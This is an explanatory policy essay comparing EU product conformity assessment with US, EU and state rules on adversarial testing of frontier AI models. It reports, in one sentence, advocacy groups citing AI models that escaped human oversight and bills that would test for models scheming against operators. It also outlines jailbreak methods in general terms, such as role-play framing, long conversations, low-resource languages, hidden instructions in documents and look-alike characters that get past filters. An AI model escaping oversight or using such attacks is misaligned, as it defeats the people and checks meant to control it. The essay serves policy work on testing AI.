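# What EU product testing teaches about requiring adversarial testing of AI by law

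## How the EU checks products before sale, and what adversarial testing of AI is

Adversarial testing of artificial intelligence, or red-teaming, means deliberately trying to make an AI model or system behave harmfully or fail, so that its developer can find the weakness and fix it. Several laws and bills require, or would require, AI developers to have their models tested this way. The European Union has required tests of ordinary products for much longer. Makers of toys, lifts, pressure equipment, medical devices, cars and many other goods must show that a product meets the law before they sell it, a procedure EU law calls conformity assessment. Some of this testing has given authorities useful evidence about safety, but some has led them to approve products that broke the rules, as in the diesel emissions scandal of 2015. People drafting a testing requirement for AI can learn from both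 outcomes, but they first need to know how the EU's checks work and how closely attacking an AI model resembles testing a car or a safety harness.

### One product's path to market

Most EU product laws follow a common template, the New Legislative Framework. The European Parliament's research service dates it to 2008, when legislators adopted a decision with model clauses for later product laws and a regulation on accreditation (EPRS, 2026). The European Commission's *The ‘Blue Guide’ on the implementation of EU product rules 2022* (2022) is the standard manual for the system. The guide is not binding, but *Updates to EU Blue Guide* (2022), a note from the chartered accountants' association ICAEW, describes it as key to interpreting the rules.

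A safety harness for roof workers counts as personal protective equipment, which has its own EU regulation, adopted in 2016. Its essential requirements are, roughly, that a harness must stop a fall before the wearer hits anything, and without a jolt strong enough to injure the wearer or break the equipment. They deliberately don't specify the width of the webbing or the pattern of the stitching. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Decision No 768/2008/EC* (2008), which contains model clauses for product laws, such laws should normally state their requirements "in terms of the results to be achieved". The wording must still be precise enough to be binding and to let an assessor judge a product against it when no technical standard exists.

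The detail usually comes from a harmonised standard. A European standards body writes it at the Commission's request, and the EU cites it in its Official Journal. For the harness, a laboratory drops a weighted dummy strapped into it and separately pulls on the attachment points with a set force. A maker who follows the standard gets a presumption of conformity, which means authorities take the harness to meet the requirements the standard covers. The maker may instead use another technical solution and prove by other means that it works.

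The maker then compiles technical documentation on the design and the test results for the assessment. Because a failed harness can kill, the 2016 regulation also requires the maker to use a notified body. This is a private or public organisation that an EU country has designated to carry out third-party conformity assessment, and the manufacturer normally pays it. The notified body examines the design and a specimen. It may take the maker's own test results into account, but according to the European Commission, the body must also do further tests of its own. If the harness passes, the notified body issues a certificate.

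The manufacturer then signs a declaration of conformity and puts the letters CE on the harness. Legally, the CE mark is the manufacturer's own statement that the product meets the applicable EU requirements, not an official approval. The manufacturer stays responsible for that statement even where a notified body did some of the checking. The number after the letters on the harness identifies the notified body involved in controlling production. Many CE-marked goods carry no number because no outside body was involved in controlling their production.

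The CE mark also relies on accreditation and market surveillance. Accreditation formally attests that a testing or certifying body is competent, impartial and consistent in its work. *AI Certification*, by Kuch and Kirmes, who both work for the German accreditation body, explains that in Europe only government-authorised accreditation bodies may give it. EU countries prefer to designate notified bodies on the basis of accreditation, though they may also evaluate them themselves. In market surveillance, public authorities check products already on sale and can order fixes, withdrawals and recalls. A withdrawal stops goods that are still in the supply chain, and a recall brings back goods that users already have. If inspectors buy ten of the harnesses from a shop and find weak stitching, the CE mark no longer protects the maker.

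The European Commission describes this system as a chain in which one weak link puts the rest at risk. Product quality depends partly on the quality of the testing, which depends on the bodies that do it, which in turn depend on the organisations that designate and accredit them. The whole system also depends on market surveillance. The chain is a useful way to understand the failures in the product record, because even a technically sound test gives no protection if nobody competent runs it or nobody checks the product afterwards.

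### The assessment modules

A roof worker's harness and a pair of sunglasses both count as protective equipment, but the harness needs more careful checking. Decision 768/2008 allows for such differences by setting out eight procedures, called modules and lettered A to H, from which the drafters of a product law can choose. Some modules cover design, some cover production and some cover both, so a full check takes one or two modules.

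| Module | Stage | Who does what |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A, internal production control | Design and production | The maker does all the checks and declares the result |
| B, type examination | Design | A notified body examines the design, a specimen or both, and certifies the type |
| C, conformity to type | Production, after B | The maker checks that its output matches the certified type |
| D, production quality assurance | Production, after B | The maker runs a quality system for manufacture and final inspection; a notified body assesses the system |
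| E, product quality assurance | Production, after B | As in D, but the system covers only final inspection and testing |
| F, product verification | Production, after B | A notified body tests every product or a statistical sample |
| G, unit verification | Design and production | A notified body verifies each individual product |
| H, full quality assurance | Design and production | The maker runs a quality system from design onwards; a notified body assesses the system |

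Most of the modules have variants that add or remove a check. A1, for instance, is module A plus tests of specific aspects of the product. Either a notified body or the manufacturer's own accredited laboratory supervises these tests. A2 adds product checks at random intervals. H1 is full quality assurance plus an examination of the design by the notified body.

The modules differ in what an outsider examines before sale. Under A, no outsider examines anything. Under B, F and G, the notified body examines the product or its design. Under D, E and H, it examines the manufacturer's quality system, meaning the procedures, inspection records, test data and staff qualifications that should produce good products. Full quality assurance (H) may well be the most demanding option in paperwork, but it assumes that a company with good procedures makes good products. For AI, the equivalent choice is whether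 the outsider attacks the developer's model or audits the developer's own process for attacking it.

Under the decision, the legislator must choose modules by weighing the type of product, the nature and degree of the risk, and the danger of imposing a procedure too burdensome for that risk. Where a third party is compulsory, the manufacturer should, if possible, have a choice between product certification and quality assurance. The European Commission turns these criteria into rules of thumb. Module A suits simple products with low risk. Complex products made in large numbers call for Module B followed by a production module, because once a notified body has certified the type, it only remains to check that each item matches it. Module G suits small series, and Module H suits manufacturers that already run a quality system from design to delivery. Within these limits, the Commission advises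 using the least onerous module that is adequate.

The regulation on protective equipment applies this at three levels. Makers of ordinary sunglasses assess their own product (module A). A bicycle helmet needs a type examination (B), after which the maker controls production alone (C). The harness also needs a type examination, and its maker must then choose between random product checks by a notified body (C2) and an approved production quality system (D).

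One of the Commission's rules of thumb is directly relevant to AI. The Commission notes that the know-how for testing new, innovative and complex products often stays with their manufacturers. In such cases, the legislator may let an accredited in-house body do work that would otherwise go to a notified body. The EU framework has long allowed this, provided the in-house body does only conformity assessment and is independent of the company's commercial, design and production departments.

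*Conformity Assessments under the EU AI Act* (Serban, Rovilos and Demetzou, 2025) explains that the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, applies the same conformity assessment model to AI systems it classes as high-risk. The Act's duty of adversarial testing for the most capable general-purpose models is separate and involves no notified body or CE mark. In March 2026, the Commission told the European Parliament that it expected to propose a revision of the conformity assessment framework, including its definitions and modules, in the third quarter of the year. In early October, the TÜV-Verband, the association of German technical inspection organisations, still described the reform as forthcoming.

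### Cars: the state signs

Motor vehicles have their own regime, which the Blue Guide does not cover. Under a 2018 regulation, a car maker applies for type-approval, which is a public authority's approval of a vehicle model based on tests of sample vehicles. The car maker applies to the approval authority of one EU country, such as Germany's Kraftfahrt-Bundesamt. A technical service, which is a laboratory acting on the authority's behalf, tests the samples or supervises tests at the manufacturer's site. If the results satisfy the rules, the authority approves the type, and the approval covers every vehicle built to it. The manufacturer then supplies each car with a certificate stating that it matches the approved type. Every other EU country must accept the approval and may not require its own tests first.

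In engineering terms, this is close to module B with an added production check, but responsibility for the result is different. For the harness, a notified body certifies the type and the maker declares conformity, while for the car, the state itself grants the approval. State approval is the stronger safeguard in law, since a public authority can refuse or withdraw it, but the authority depends on measurements that the technical service made or watched. An approval from one country holds in all 27 member states, so buyers across the Union depend on the care of whichever authority the manufacturer went to.

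### What an adversarial test consists of

Suppose a bank wants to offer its customers a chatbot built on a large language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to answer in writing. Before launch, the bank hires people to attack the chatbot. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) uses such a chatbot as its example.

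The bank and the testers first agree on what would count as a failure, such as revealing another customer's data or coaching someone through a fraud. They also decide whether to test the bare model or the whole product with its filters and instructions. These decisions affect the result more than one might expect. For example, a chatbot that never explains how to pick a lock may still reveal account details. Srivastava and colleagues point out that attacks from outside the chatbot's field can give a misleading picture of its security, and they propose scoring these attacks separately from ones that fit the context.

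Testers may get access only to the chat window that any customer would see. They may instead get a version with the filters switched off, which shows what happens if an attacker gets around them, or access to the model's internal workings. The terms of the test normally also set how long the testers have and how many attempts they may make. Two teams with the same scope but different access are running different tests, so a report that omits what access the testers had is hard to interpret.

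The tester then attacks the model, for example by asking for something forbidden under the cover of a story, building up to it over a long conversation, switching to a language in which the model had less safety training, or hiding an instruction in a document that the chatbot will read. A successful attempt to get around a model's restrictions is called a jailbreak. Some methods are very simple. In one study that Srivastava and colleagues review, disguises such as invisible characters and look-alike letters got past widely used protective filters in up to 100% of cases. People write many attacks by hand, but programs now generate far more, often with a second AI model that proposes an attack, reads the reply and tries again.

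The usual measure is the attack success rate, the number of attempts that produced a forbidden reply divided by the total number of attempts. If 30 of 2,000 attempts produce such replies, the rate is 1.5%. When there are thousands of replies, another AI model often grades them, and it flags some harmless replies and misses some harmful ones. Missing harmful replies is the more dangerous mistake for a regulator, because a grader that misses half of them halves the reported rate and makes the chatbot look safer than it is.

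The testers then write a report. A useful report lists the attacks that worked, how often they worked, what access the testers had, and how serious the consequences would be. The developer fixes what it can by training the chatbot further, adding a filter or restricting what the chatbot may do. The testers then repeat the old attacks and try variations, since a repair may block one wording without fixing the underlying weakness. Srivastava and colleagues recommend repeating this cycle, especially when the application's structure changes.

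Benchmarking differs from adversarial testing, although the two often appear side by side in developers' safety reports. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a fixed scoring rule, so scores can be compared between models and over time. An adversarial tester reads the last reply before deciding what to try next, so the attacks can differ from one exercise to another. ASTRAL, a system in the review that generates new test prompts automatically, brought out substantially more unsafe behaviour than fixed collections did. *Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, which Srivastava and colleagues also cover, treats red-teaming and benchmarking as fundamentally different activities.

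The distinction between adversarial testing and fixed tests is not always clear in practice, because researchers also publish known kinds of attack as fixed benchmarks. One example is JailBench, a Chinese-language benchmark whose test questions include jailbreaks. Such benchmarks are useful for checking that old weaknesses remain fixed. But a developer who only runs a benchmark has not searched for new weaknesses, and a law that requires "adversarial testing" without defining it further may allow this.

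### Known quantities and unknown failures

A laboratory that drops a dummy in a harness knows in advance that it will check the force on the body, the length of the fall and whether the stitching holds. These checks are based on experience with real falls and broken equipment. A second laboratory testing the same harness to the same standard should get nearly the same figures, and if it does not, one of the two has made an error. An adversarial tester of AI has no such list of checks and looks for a way the system can fail that the developer did not foresee. Whether the tester finds one depends on skill, time, access and luck.

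Two testers can report different results for the same model because one tries an attack more times than the other. Suppose that a certain style of attack works once in a hundred tries, and that each try is independent. A tester who tries it ten times will see no failure about 90% of the time (0.99 to the tenth power). A tester who tries it 500 times will miss the weakness less than 1% of the time. If neither tester thinks of that style of attack, neither will find the weakness, however many other attacks they try.

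Product law addresses part of this problem through sampling. Where a law provides for checks on finished products, the European Parliament and Council require it to specify the tests, the sampling scheme and the properties of the statistical method. A random sample of harnesses from a batch supports a conclusion about the whole batch. Attacks on a chatbot are not a random sample, because nobody can list everything that people might type. Ten thousand attempts without a failure are therefore good evidence about attacks of that kind but rather weak evidence about other kinds.

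This is a serious difficulty for the institutions that run conformity assessment. Kuch and Kirmes insist that assessment methods be objective, reproducible and comparable, since otherwise one country has no reason to accept another's certificate. They find that AI testing does not yet meet this standard, because there is no agreed quantity for a model's robustness, no threshold above which a model counts as robust, and no standard procedure for measuring it. They also distinguish the tests developers use while building a system from the tests that can support a certificate, which need validation and international agreement. For complex models whose behaviour nobody can fully predict, they would therefore rely on certifying the developer's management system, which they call "the only trust anchor available".

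That conclusion is consistent, but it should worry anyone who wants the testing to be meaningful. Like modules D, E and H, it has an outsider study the company's procedures because the product itself is hard to measure. It also seems to ask too much of a test, because the findings of a red-team exercise can very often be reproduced even though the search cannot. Once a tester has written down the prompt that made the bank's chatbot reveal account data, another laboratory can run it fifty times and count how often it works. Srivastava and colleagues suggest something similar for the overall success rate, which a series of runs can usefully estimate even though a single session may not repeat, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. An adversarial test can therefore prove a weakness to roughly the standard that accreditation bodies want, but it cannot prove to that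 standard that no weakness exists, which a safety certificate would require.

Conventional product testing also depends on judgement. Someone has to decide what to measure, and the choice can be wrong. Laboratory instruments can measure a car's exhaust repeatedly and precisely, but for years the results were a poor guide to what diesel cars emitted on the road. Notified bodies must also be able to judge products for which no harmonised standard exists, which takes expert judgement as well as measurement. Conventional and adversarial testing differ greatly, but product regulators have already faced some of the problems that an AI law will meet.

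That narrows what someone drafting a law can usefully ask about the EU's record. A compulsory test is informative if a bad product has a real chance of failing it and someone must act when it does. The useful questions are which features of the EU's product tests made them informative in this sense, and which of those features still help when nobody knows beforehand what the failure will look like.

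## What laws and bills now require of AI developers

Laws and bills on frontier AI (the most capable general models) all use words such as testing, evaluation and audit, but they impose very different duties. Under some, the developer attacks its own model and writes up the results. Under others, a government agency gets a copy of the model, or an outside firm reads the developer's procedures and interviews its staff. To compare them, a drafter needs to know who tests, who chooses and pays the tester, what access the tester gets, whether a bad result can stop the release, and what the penalty is.

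### The EU: developers test their own models

Article 55 of the AI Act covers general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable general models. The Act presumes that a model is in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The provider, the company that puts the model on the market, must evaluate it with state-of-the-art methods, "including conducting and documenting adversarial testing". The purpose is to find and reduce systemic risks, such as the model helping someone build a biological weapon. These duties have applied since August 2025.

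The article specifies little else. It doesn't prescribe particular attacks or a minimum level of effort, whereas China's rules even prescribe sets of test questions. It also doesn't require outside testers. An annex on documentation calls for a description of the provider's "internal and/or external" adversarial testing, so a company that used only its own staff could comply.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025, goes further. Signing it is voluntary, but signatories can rely on it to show that they comply with the Act until a harmonised standard exists. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, and Meta declined. Under the Code's safety chapter, signatories commit to having independent outside evaluators test a model for systemic risks, in addition to their own testing. The evaluators must know the risk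 in question, have experience of testing models and keep information secure. The developer appoints them, and the Code does not require anyone else to pay them.

There are two exceptions. A developer needs no outside evaluators if its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already gone through the full assessment. It may also go ahead without them if it searched early, for example through an open call lasting 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The second exception is understandable while few organisations can do this work, but a developer can create the shortage itself by offering poor terms or asking for credentials that hardly anyone has.

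The Code is fairly demanding about access. For monitoring after release, signatories give outside evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model, the version with the fewest safeguards, and the reasoning the model writes out before it answers. They also agree not to train the model on the evaluators' prompts without permission.

The developer decides whether a bad result stops the release. Signatories set their own criteria for acceptable risk and commit not to proceed when a model fails them. The Commission's AI Office doesn't approve models in advance. Once a model is on the market, the Commission can test it or appoint independent experts to do so, and can order the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it. It can also fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It has held these powers since August 2026.

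The most capable general models therefore do not have to be assessed by a notified body. Article 55 is close to module A of the EU's product rules, with a public authority that can step in later. Under Article 55, a company's own testers need neither accreditation nor independence from the rest of the company, both of which product law requires of in-house bodies that stand in for a notified body.

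Notified bodies do have a role in the Act's other track, for AI systems that it classes as high-risk because of their use. Under Article 43, the provider assesses its own system for most listed uses, such as screening job applicants, scoring borrowers or marking exams. For biometric systems, such as face recognition, the provider may choose between self-assessment and a notified body if it has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications. Otherwise, including when no such standards or specifications exist, it must use a notified body. AI that forms part of a product with its own EU safety law, such as a medical device, goes through that law's usual procedure, which often involves a notified body.

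A notified body working under the AI Act examines the provider's quality management system and technical documentation. If the body isn't satisfied with the provider's tests, it must run its own, and as a last resort it can demand access to the trained model and its parameters. If it refuses the certificate, the provider may not sell the system. The law requires high-risk systems to resist attempts to exploit their weaknesses, but it doesn't specify red-teaming as the way to prove that they do. Fines for breaches can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

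These requirements do not apply yet. The EU's 2026 amendments postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed high-risk uses, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Until then, Article 55 is the only EU provision in effect that requires adversarial testing of AI.

### The US: handing the model to the government

In the United States, federal testing before release is voluntary, and companies that decline it face no penalty. Under Executive Order 14409, companies may give the government a covered model for cybersecurity testing up to 30 days before its planned release, according to *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*, a briefing by the law firm King & Spalding.

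Because the criteria for these reviews are secret, outsiders cannot tell whether a dangerous model would have had a real chance of failing. In August 2026, Senator Mark Warner of Virginia and four fellow Democrats questioned the administration about its "opaque standards" for evaluating a model's risk to national security, according to his office's *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026). Two months later, Gold (2026) reported in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* that the framework was still secret.

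The government has also acted without a developer's consent, when the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's model Fable because of a security vulnerability. LawAI, a legal research institute, takes no position on whether the decision was wise but objects to how it was made. It says the department used ad hoc powers that were not designed for frontier AI and may be open to legal challenge, and that the company got no due process. These objections are an argument for laws that specify in advance who may stop a model and on what evidence.

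Warner's bill before the U.S. Senate, the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (S.5061), would require a provider to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a model at least 21 days before release. That access would include the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how it behaves. A tester who has the weights can run the model without the company's filters or monitoring, which a chat window doesn't allow.

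The bill defines a frontier model as one that performs, or could be modified to perform, at a high level on tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health. A new Artificial Intelligence Risk Board would work out how to measure this. The NSA would run a test-bed where outside experts could try models before release and operators of power grids and other critical systems could see how a model affects their own software.

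S.5061 is much weaker on what happens after testing. The NSA would issue "voluntary security guidance" based on the tests, which the developer could ignore. King & Spalding note that the bill requires neither government approval before release nor any repair. The offence is failing to give access, and the fine is at least $100,000 a day after the developer has had seven days to comply. But the fine is charged for each day the model is on the market without the NSA's guidance, and the bill sets no deadline for that guidance, so a company's liability depends partly on how fast the agency works. More seriously, a developer could legally put a model on sale on day 22 even if it did terribly in the tests.

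Warner's later bill goes further. It is called the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026 (Belmore, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, 2026). According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), it would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, whose technical and security rules would bind developers. Developers would have to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release and put safety plans in place. They would also have to report incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if there was an imminent threat to national security. On 29 September 2026 Warner asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which a single objection defeats, and Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, objected.

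The bill had no number when Roll Call described it, so anyone using the 45-day rule should check it against the printed text. The article doesn't mention penalties or whether the board could hold back a model that failed. Either way, enforceable standards would go well beyond the advice under S.5061, because a developer could fail to meet them.

An older Senate bill, which Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, would require testing by the Department of Energy before release. The department would have 90 days to start standardised evaluations, some of them classified, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. These would estimate how likely a model is to escape human control, scheme against its operators or help a foreign adversary build weapons. The bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶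 operations, ten times the EU's threshold.

### The FRONTIER Act: outside auditors

In July 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives. Under the bill, private firms, some of them licensed by the government, would examine developers. The bill also uses the threshold of 10²⁶ operations and places heavier duties on larger companies.

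A large frontier developer is one that, over three years, took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It would have to write and publish a safety framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. Each year it would hire an outside auditor to check whether it follows the framework. The developer would choose and pay the auditor, but neither could hold a financial interest in the other, and the fee could not depend on the findings. The auditor would get access to records, staff and systems, though the developer could insist that the auditor work on the developer's premises and take no notes away. The developer would publish the auditor's report with redactions.

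This audit is a check on consistency. A developer with an undemanding framework that it follows faithfully would pass.

The bill addresses that weakness only for very large developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. They would have to hire an independent verification organisation, a private body licensed by the Commerce Department. It would judge whether the framework and the company's risk controls are adequate, and report to the developer and the department at the same time, at least every six months. Its review would include models that the company uses only internally. The report would have to list any limits the developer placed on access, a good rule that other drafters could copy.

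If the verifier recommends changes, the developer has 14 days to state its plans. The verifier then has seven more days to give a signed opinion on whether those plans are enough, and the department receives that opinion within 30 days of the original report. An unfavourable opinion doesn't automatically stop anything. The department could later write rules that make corrective action compulsory in some circumstances, but the text doesn't specify which.

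The Secretary of Commerce could stop a model only if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A verifier that found such a risk would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days on a preliminary determination. A final order would last 90 days and be renewable. No federal officer, including the president, could restrict a model on this ground in any other way, which would prevent much of the improvising that LawAI criticises.

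Ordinary breaches of the audit and reporting duties could cost up to $1 million per violation, with each day counted as a separate violation. Defying an emergency order could cost up to $10 million a day, and wilful defiance could bring up to ten years in prison.

Two features of the FRONTIER Act limit its use as a testing mandate. It defines catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident. A chatbot that gave away bank customers' data would fall outside that definition unless the losses exceeded $1 billion. The bill also doesn't require anyone to attack the model. The word "red-teaming" appears only once, in a list of matters that states could no longer force developers to disclose. The developer's framework must explain how it uses third parties to assess risk, and a good verifier would surely want to see attacks. But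 a review of policies, controls and interviews could satisfy the text, much as modules D, E and H let a notified body assess a manufacturer's quality system.

### The White House Accord

On the day Cruz blocked Warner's bill, President Trump hosted technology executives at the White House, where they signed voluntary commitments called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI of every kind, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* in November.) Roll Call quotes what appears to be the same document under the title "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". It makes each company responsible for developing its own technology safely and states that "it may make sense to codify these steps" in law over time.

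On 3 December the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. This sequence may simply reflect haste, but auditors hired before the standards are set will probably start from what their clients already do.

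The Accord's one clear advantage over every bill in Congress is that its signatories have already agreed to it. But it gives auditors no legal right of access and the government no power to penalize a company that violates it.

### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Both laws require large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report on the risks of new models when they release them. Developers must also describe how they use outside assessors, but they do not have to hire any. An earlier version of the California bill would have required yearly independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before the bill passed.

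The California and New York laws are stronger on incidents. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical incident to the state's emergency office, and 24 hours to alert law enforcement if the threat is imminent (California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, 2025). New York allows 72 hours for incident reports. California also protects employees who report certain dangers, which matters because staff may be the only people who know that a test went badly. California's fines reach $1 million per violation, and New York's reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

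*Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks, which are common to these laws, a similar one in Illinois and international approaches. That seems right, but it is also a warning to drafters, because governments have agreed most readily on the duty that sets the weakest requirements for testing. A framework only describes how a company will look for danger.

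| Measure | Who tests or audits | Who chooses and pays | Access | Can a bad result stop release? | Penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Act, Article 55, with the Code | Developer; Code signatories add outside evaluators | Developer | Under the Code, includes versions with few safeguards | The developer decides; the Commission can restrict or recall later | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
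| AI Act, Article 43 (from December 2027) | Developer, or a notified body for some systems | Developer | Documents and data; the model itself as a last resort | Yes, where a notified body must certify | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| Executive Order 14409 | Federal government | Government | Whatever the company offers, up to 30 days before release | No | None |
| S.5061 | NSA and users of its test-bed | Government | Model and weights, 21 days before release | No | At least $100,000 a day |
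| Bill blocked on 29 September | AI Safety Board | Government | New models, 45 days before release | Not in Roll Call's account | Not in Roll Call's account |
| FRONTIER Act, large developers | Outside auditor, on compliance only | Developer | Records, staff and systems | Only by emergency order | Up to $1 million a day |
| FRONTIER Act, very large developers | The auditor, plus a licensed verifier | Developer | As above, unredacted | Only by emergency order | Up to $1 million a day |
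| White House Accord | Internal team and outside auditor | Developer | No legal right | No | None |
| California SB 53 | Developer | Developer | None required for outsiders | No | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Developer | Developer | None required for outsiders | No | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |

The fines are hard to compare because some accrue daily and others depend on the size of the company. For a developer with €20 billion in annual sales, the EU's maximum fine would be €600 million. S.5061's minimum fine would total $36.5 million over a full year, which such a company could treat as a cost of doing business.

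### Arguments over a mandate

On 16 September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and the Future of Life Institute, asked Senate leaders for audits that are "both mandatory and conducted independently". They point to models that escaped human oversight over the summer and to companies that were not fully open about such incidents. They argue that voluntary transparency goes only as far as companies allow. They also want the government to set safety standards and states to keep the right to go further. Senator Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, has a similar plan that includes mandatory standards and continuous independent testing, as Stiffler (2026) reports in *Sen. Maria Cantwell outlines six-point plan to regulate frontier AI*.

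Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat who co-sponsored the blocked bill, asked the Senate whether companies heading for the largest share offerings in history would put safety ahead of their valuations. His argument about incentives does not depend on executives being dishonest, since they can sincerely believe in their company's model and still stop looking for faults too early.

Support for compulsory testing crosses party lines to some degree. In a Washington Post article on the day of the blocked vote, Hawley called for mandatory testing before release on national security grounds. Earlier that month, he and Blumenthal had pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill, according to Solender (2026) in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. The industry is not uniformly opposed to legislation either. Gold and Wu (2026) reported in *AI risk warnings belie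 lack of consensus in Congress* that OpenAI was the most supportive of bipartisan talks in the Senate.

Those who prefer voluntary commitments give different reasons. When asked why technology leaders should regulate themselves, Trump replied, "Because they're outstanding people." The Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, pointed to the industry's promise of internal controls and several layers of review, and said that Congress would continue to deliberate. Thom Tillis, a Republican senator from North Carolina, suggested starting with rules that the industry thinks it can work under and "some sort of a certification", perhaps like international standards for quality management. Tillis's idea is the closest to existing EU practice, and it carries the same risk that a certificate for good procedures will be mistaken for evidence of a safe model.

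Cruz's objections deserve more attention from a drafter because they concern the bill's design. Cruz shares the concern about AI safety and is working on a catastrophic-risk bill with the Republican leader John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. But Cruz thinks Warner's bill would give too much power to the safety board and the Commerce Department, and would prefer a role for "independent judges". Cruz also wants a federal law to deal with the patchwork of state rules, and warns against legislating hastily during a race with China. The concern about power is reasonable. An agency that can hold back a product worth billions needs clear criteria and an appeal process, and the Fable episode shows what happens without them. A law can provide both and still make the test compulsory, as the FRONTIER Act tries to do with its hearings, time limits and court review.

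Firms also worry about what outsiders will see. NetChoice, a technology industry group, broadly supported the Great American AI Act, the June draft that the FRONTIER Act developed from. But its policy director, Patrick Hedger, objected in a statement to an "aggressive auditing regime" and to data-sharing rules that could expose trade secrets (Roll Call, 2026). The FRONTIER Act lets developers impose security rules on auditors, which partly addresses his objections. But if those rules stop auditors from taking notes away, they will find it harder to check an awkward result with a colleague.

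The concern about delay is harder to assess. A wait of 21 or 45 days can overlap with the developer's own final testing, so it may add little time. But the overlap works only if the developer stops changing the model while outsiders test it, which is a real constraint for companies that keep adjusting a model until launch.

The states' powers may be as hard to settle as the testing requirements. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on developers concerning risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that similar language in the June draft could override three states' frontier AI laws. *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, reports that the sponsors of the California, New York and Illinois laws have asked AI companies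 for an independently verified pact to slow the development of more powerful models until safety research catches up.

A compromise looked possible in mid-September, when Senate negotiators had a draft with a duty of care for AI firms, a federal power to block unsafe models and an override of state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Two weeks later, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported that the talks had stalled. Congress then left for the midterm elections, and by early December none of these bills had become law. Any that do not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

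## Deciding what goes in the law and what goes in a technical standard

Anyone drafting a testing requirement must first decide how much of the test to describe in the law. The shortest option is a broad duty to "test adversarially", which is roughly what Article 55 of the AI Act imposes. Such a duty stays current as attack methods change, but a company can claim to have met it after very little work. Lawmakers can instead state the result they want and leave the test to a technical standard, as the EU does for roof workers' harnesses. Or they can specify the test in the law, including the number of questions and the pass mark. This makes a company's obligations clear, but it also lets the company prepare for that exact test, as car makers did with the emissions test.

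Since 1985, when its "New Approach" confined product laws to essential requirements, the EU has relied mainly on standards for the technical detail. Its experience shows what lawmakers gain and lose by leaving that detail to standards.

### How a standard gets its legal force

The process for producing an AI Act standard starts with a request from the European Commission to one or more of the three European standards bodies, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI. CEN and CENELEC set up a joint AI committee, JTC 21, in June 2021. The Commission sent them its first request in 2023, before the AI Act became law, and replaced it with an amended one in 2025. The first standard to complete the process was EN 18286, which covers quality management in companies that provide AI systems.

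Experts appointed by national standards bodies draft the standards. The European Commission told the European Ombudsman in February 2026 that seven of its officials follow JTC 21's work and advise on the law, but do not vote or write drafts. A year earlier, officials had reviewed all the AI drafts and found problems with the level of detail and with how the standards fitted together. The Commission also concluded that ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international standard for AI management, could not serve as the quality management standard because its concept of risk differs too much from the AI Act's.

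A finished draft goes to public enquiry, when outsiders can comment, and then normally to a formal vote. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC decided to skip that vote for delayed AI standards if the enquiry went well. But according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), the committee would address the enquiry comments only in the next version. CEN and CENELEC might therefore publish a standard with a serious gap that a critic had already pointed out.

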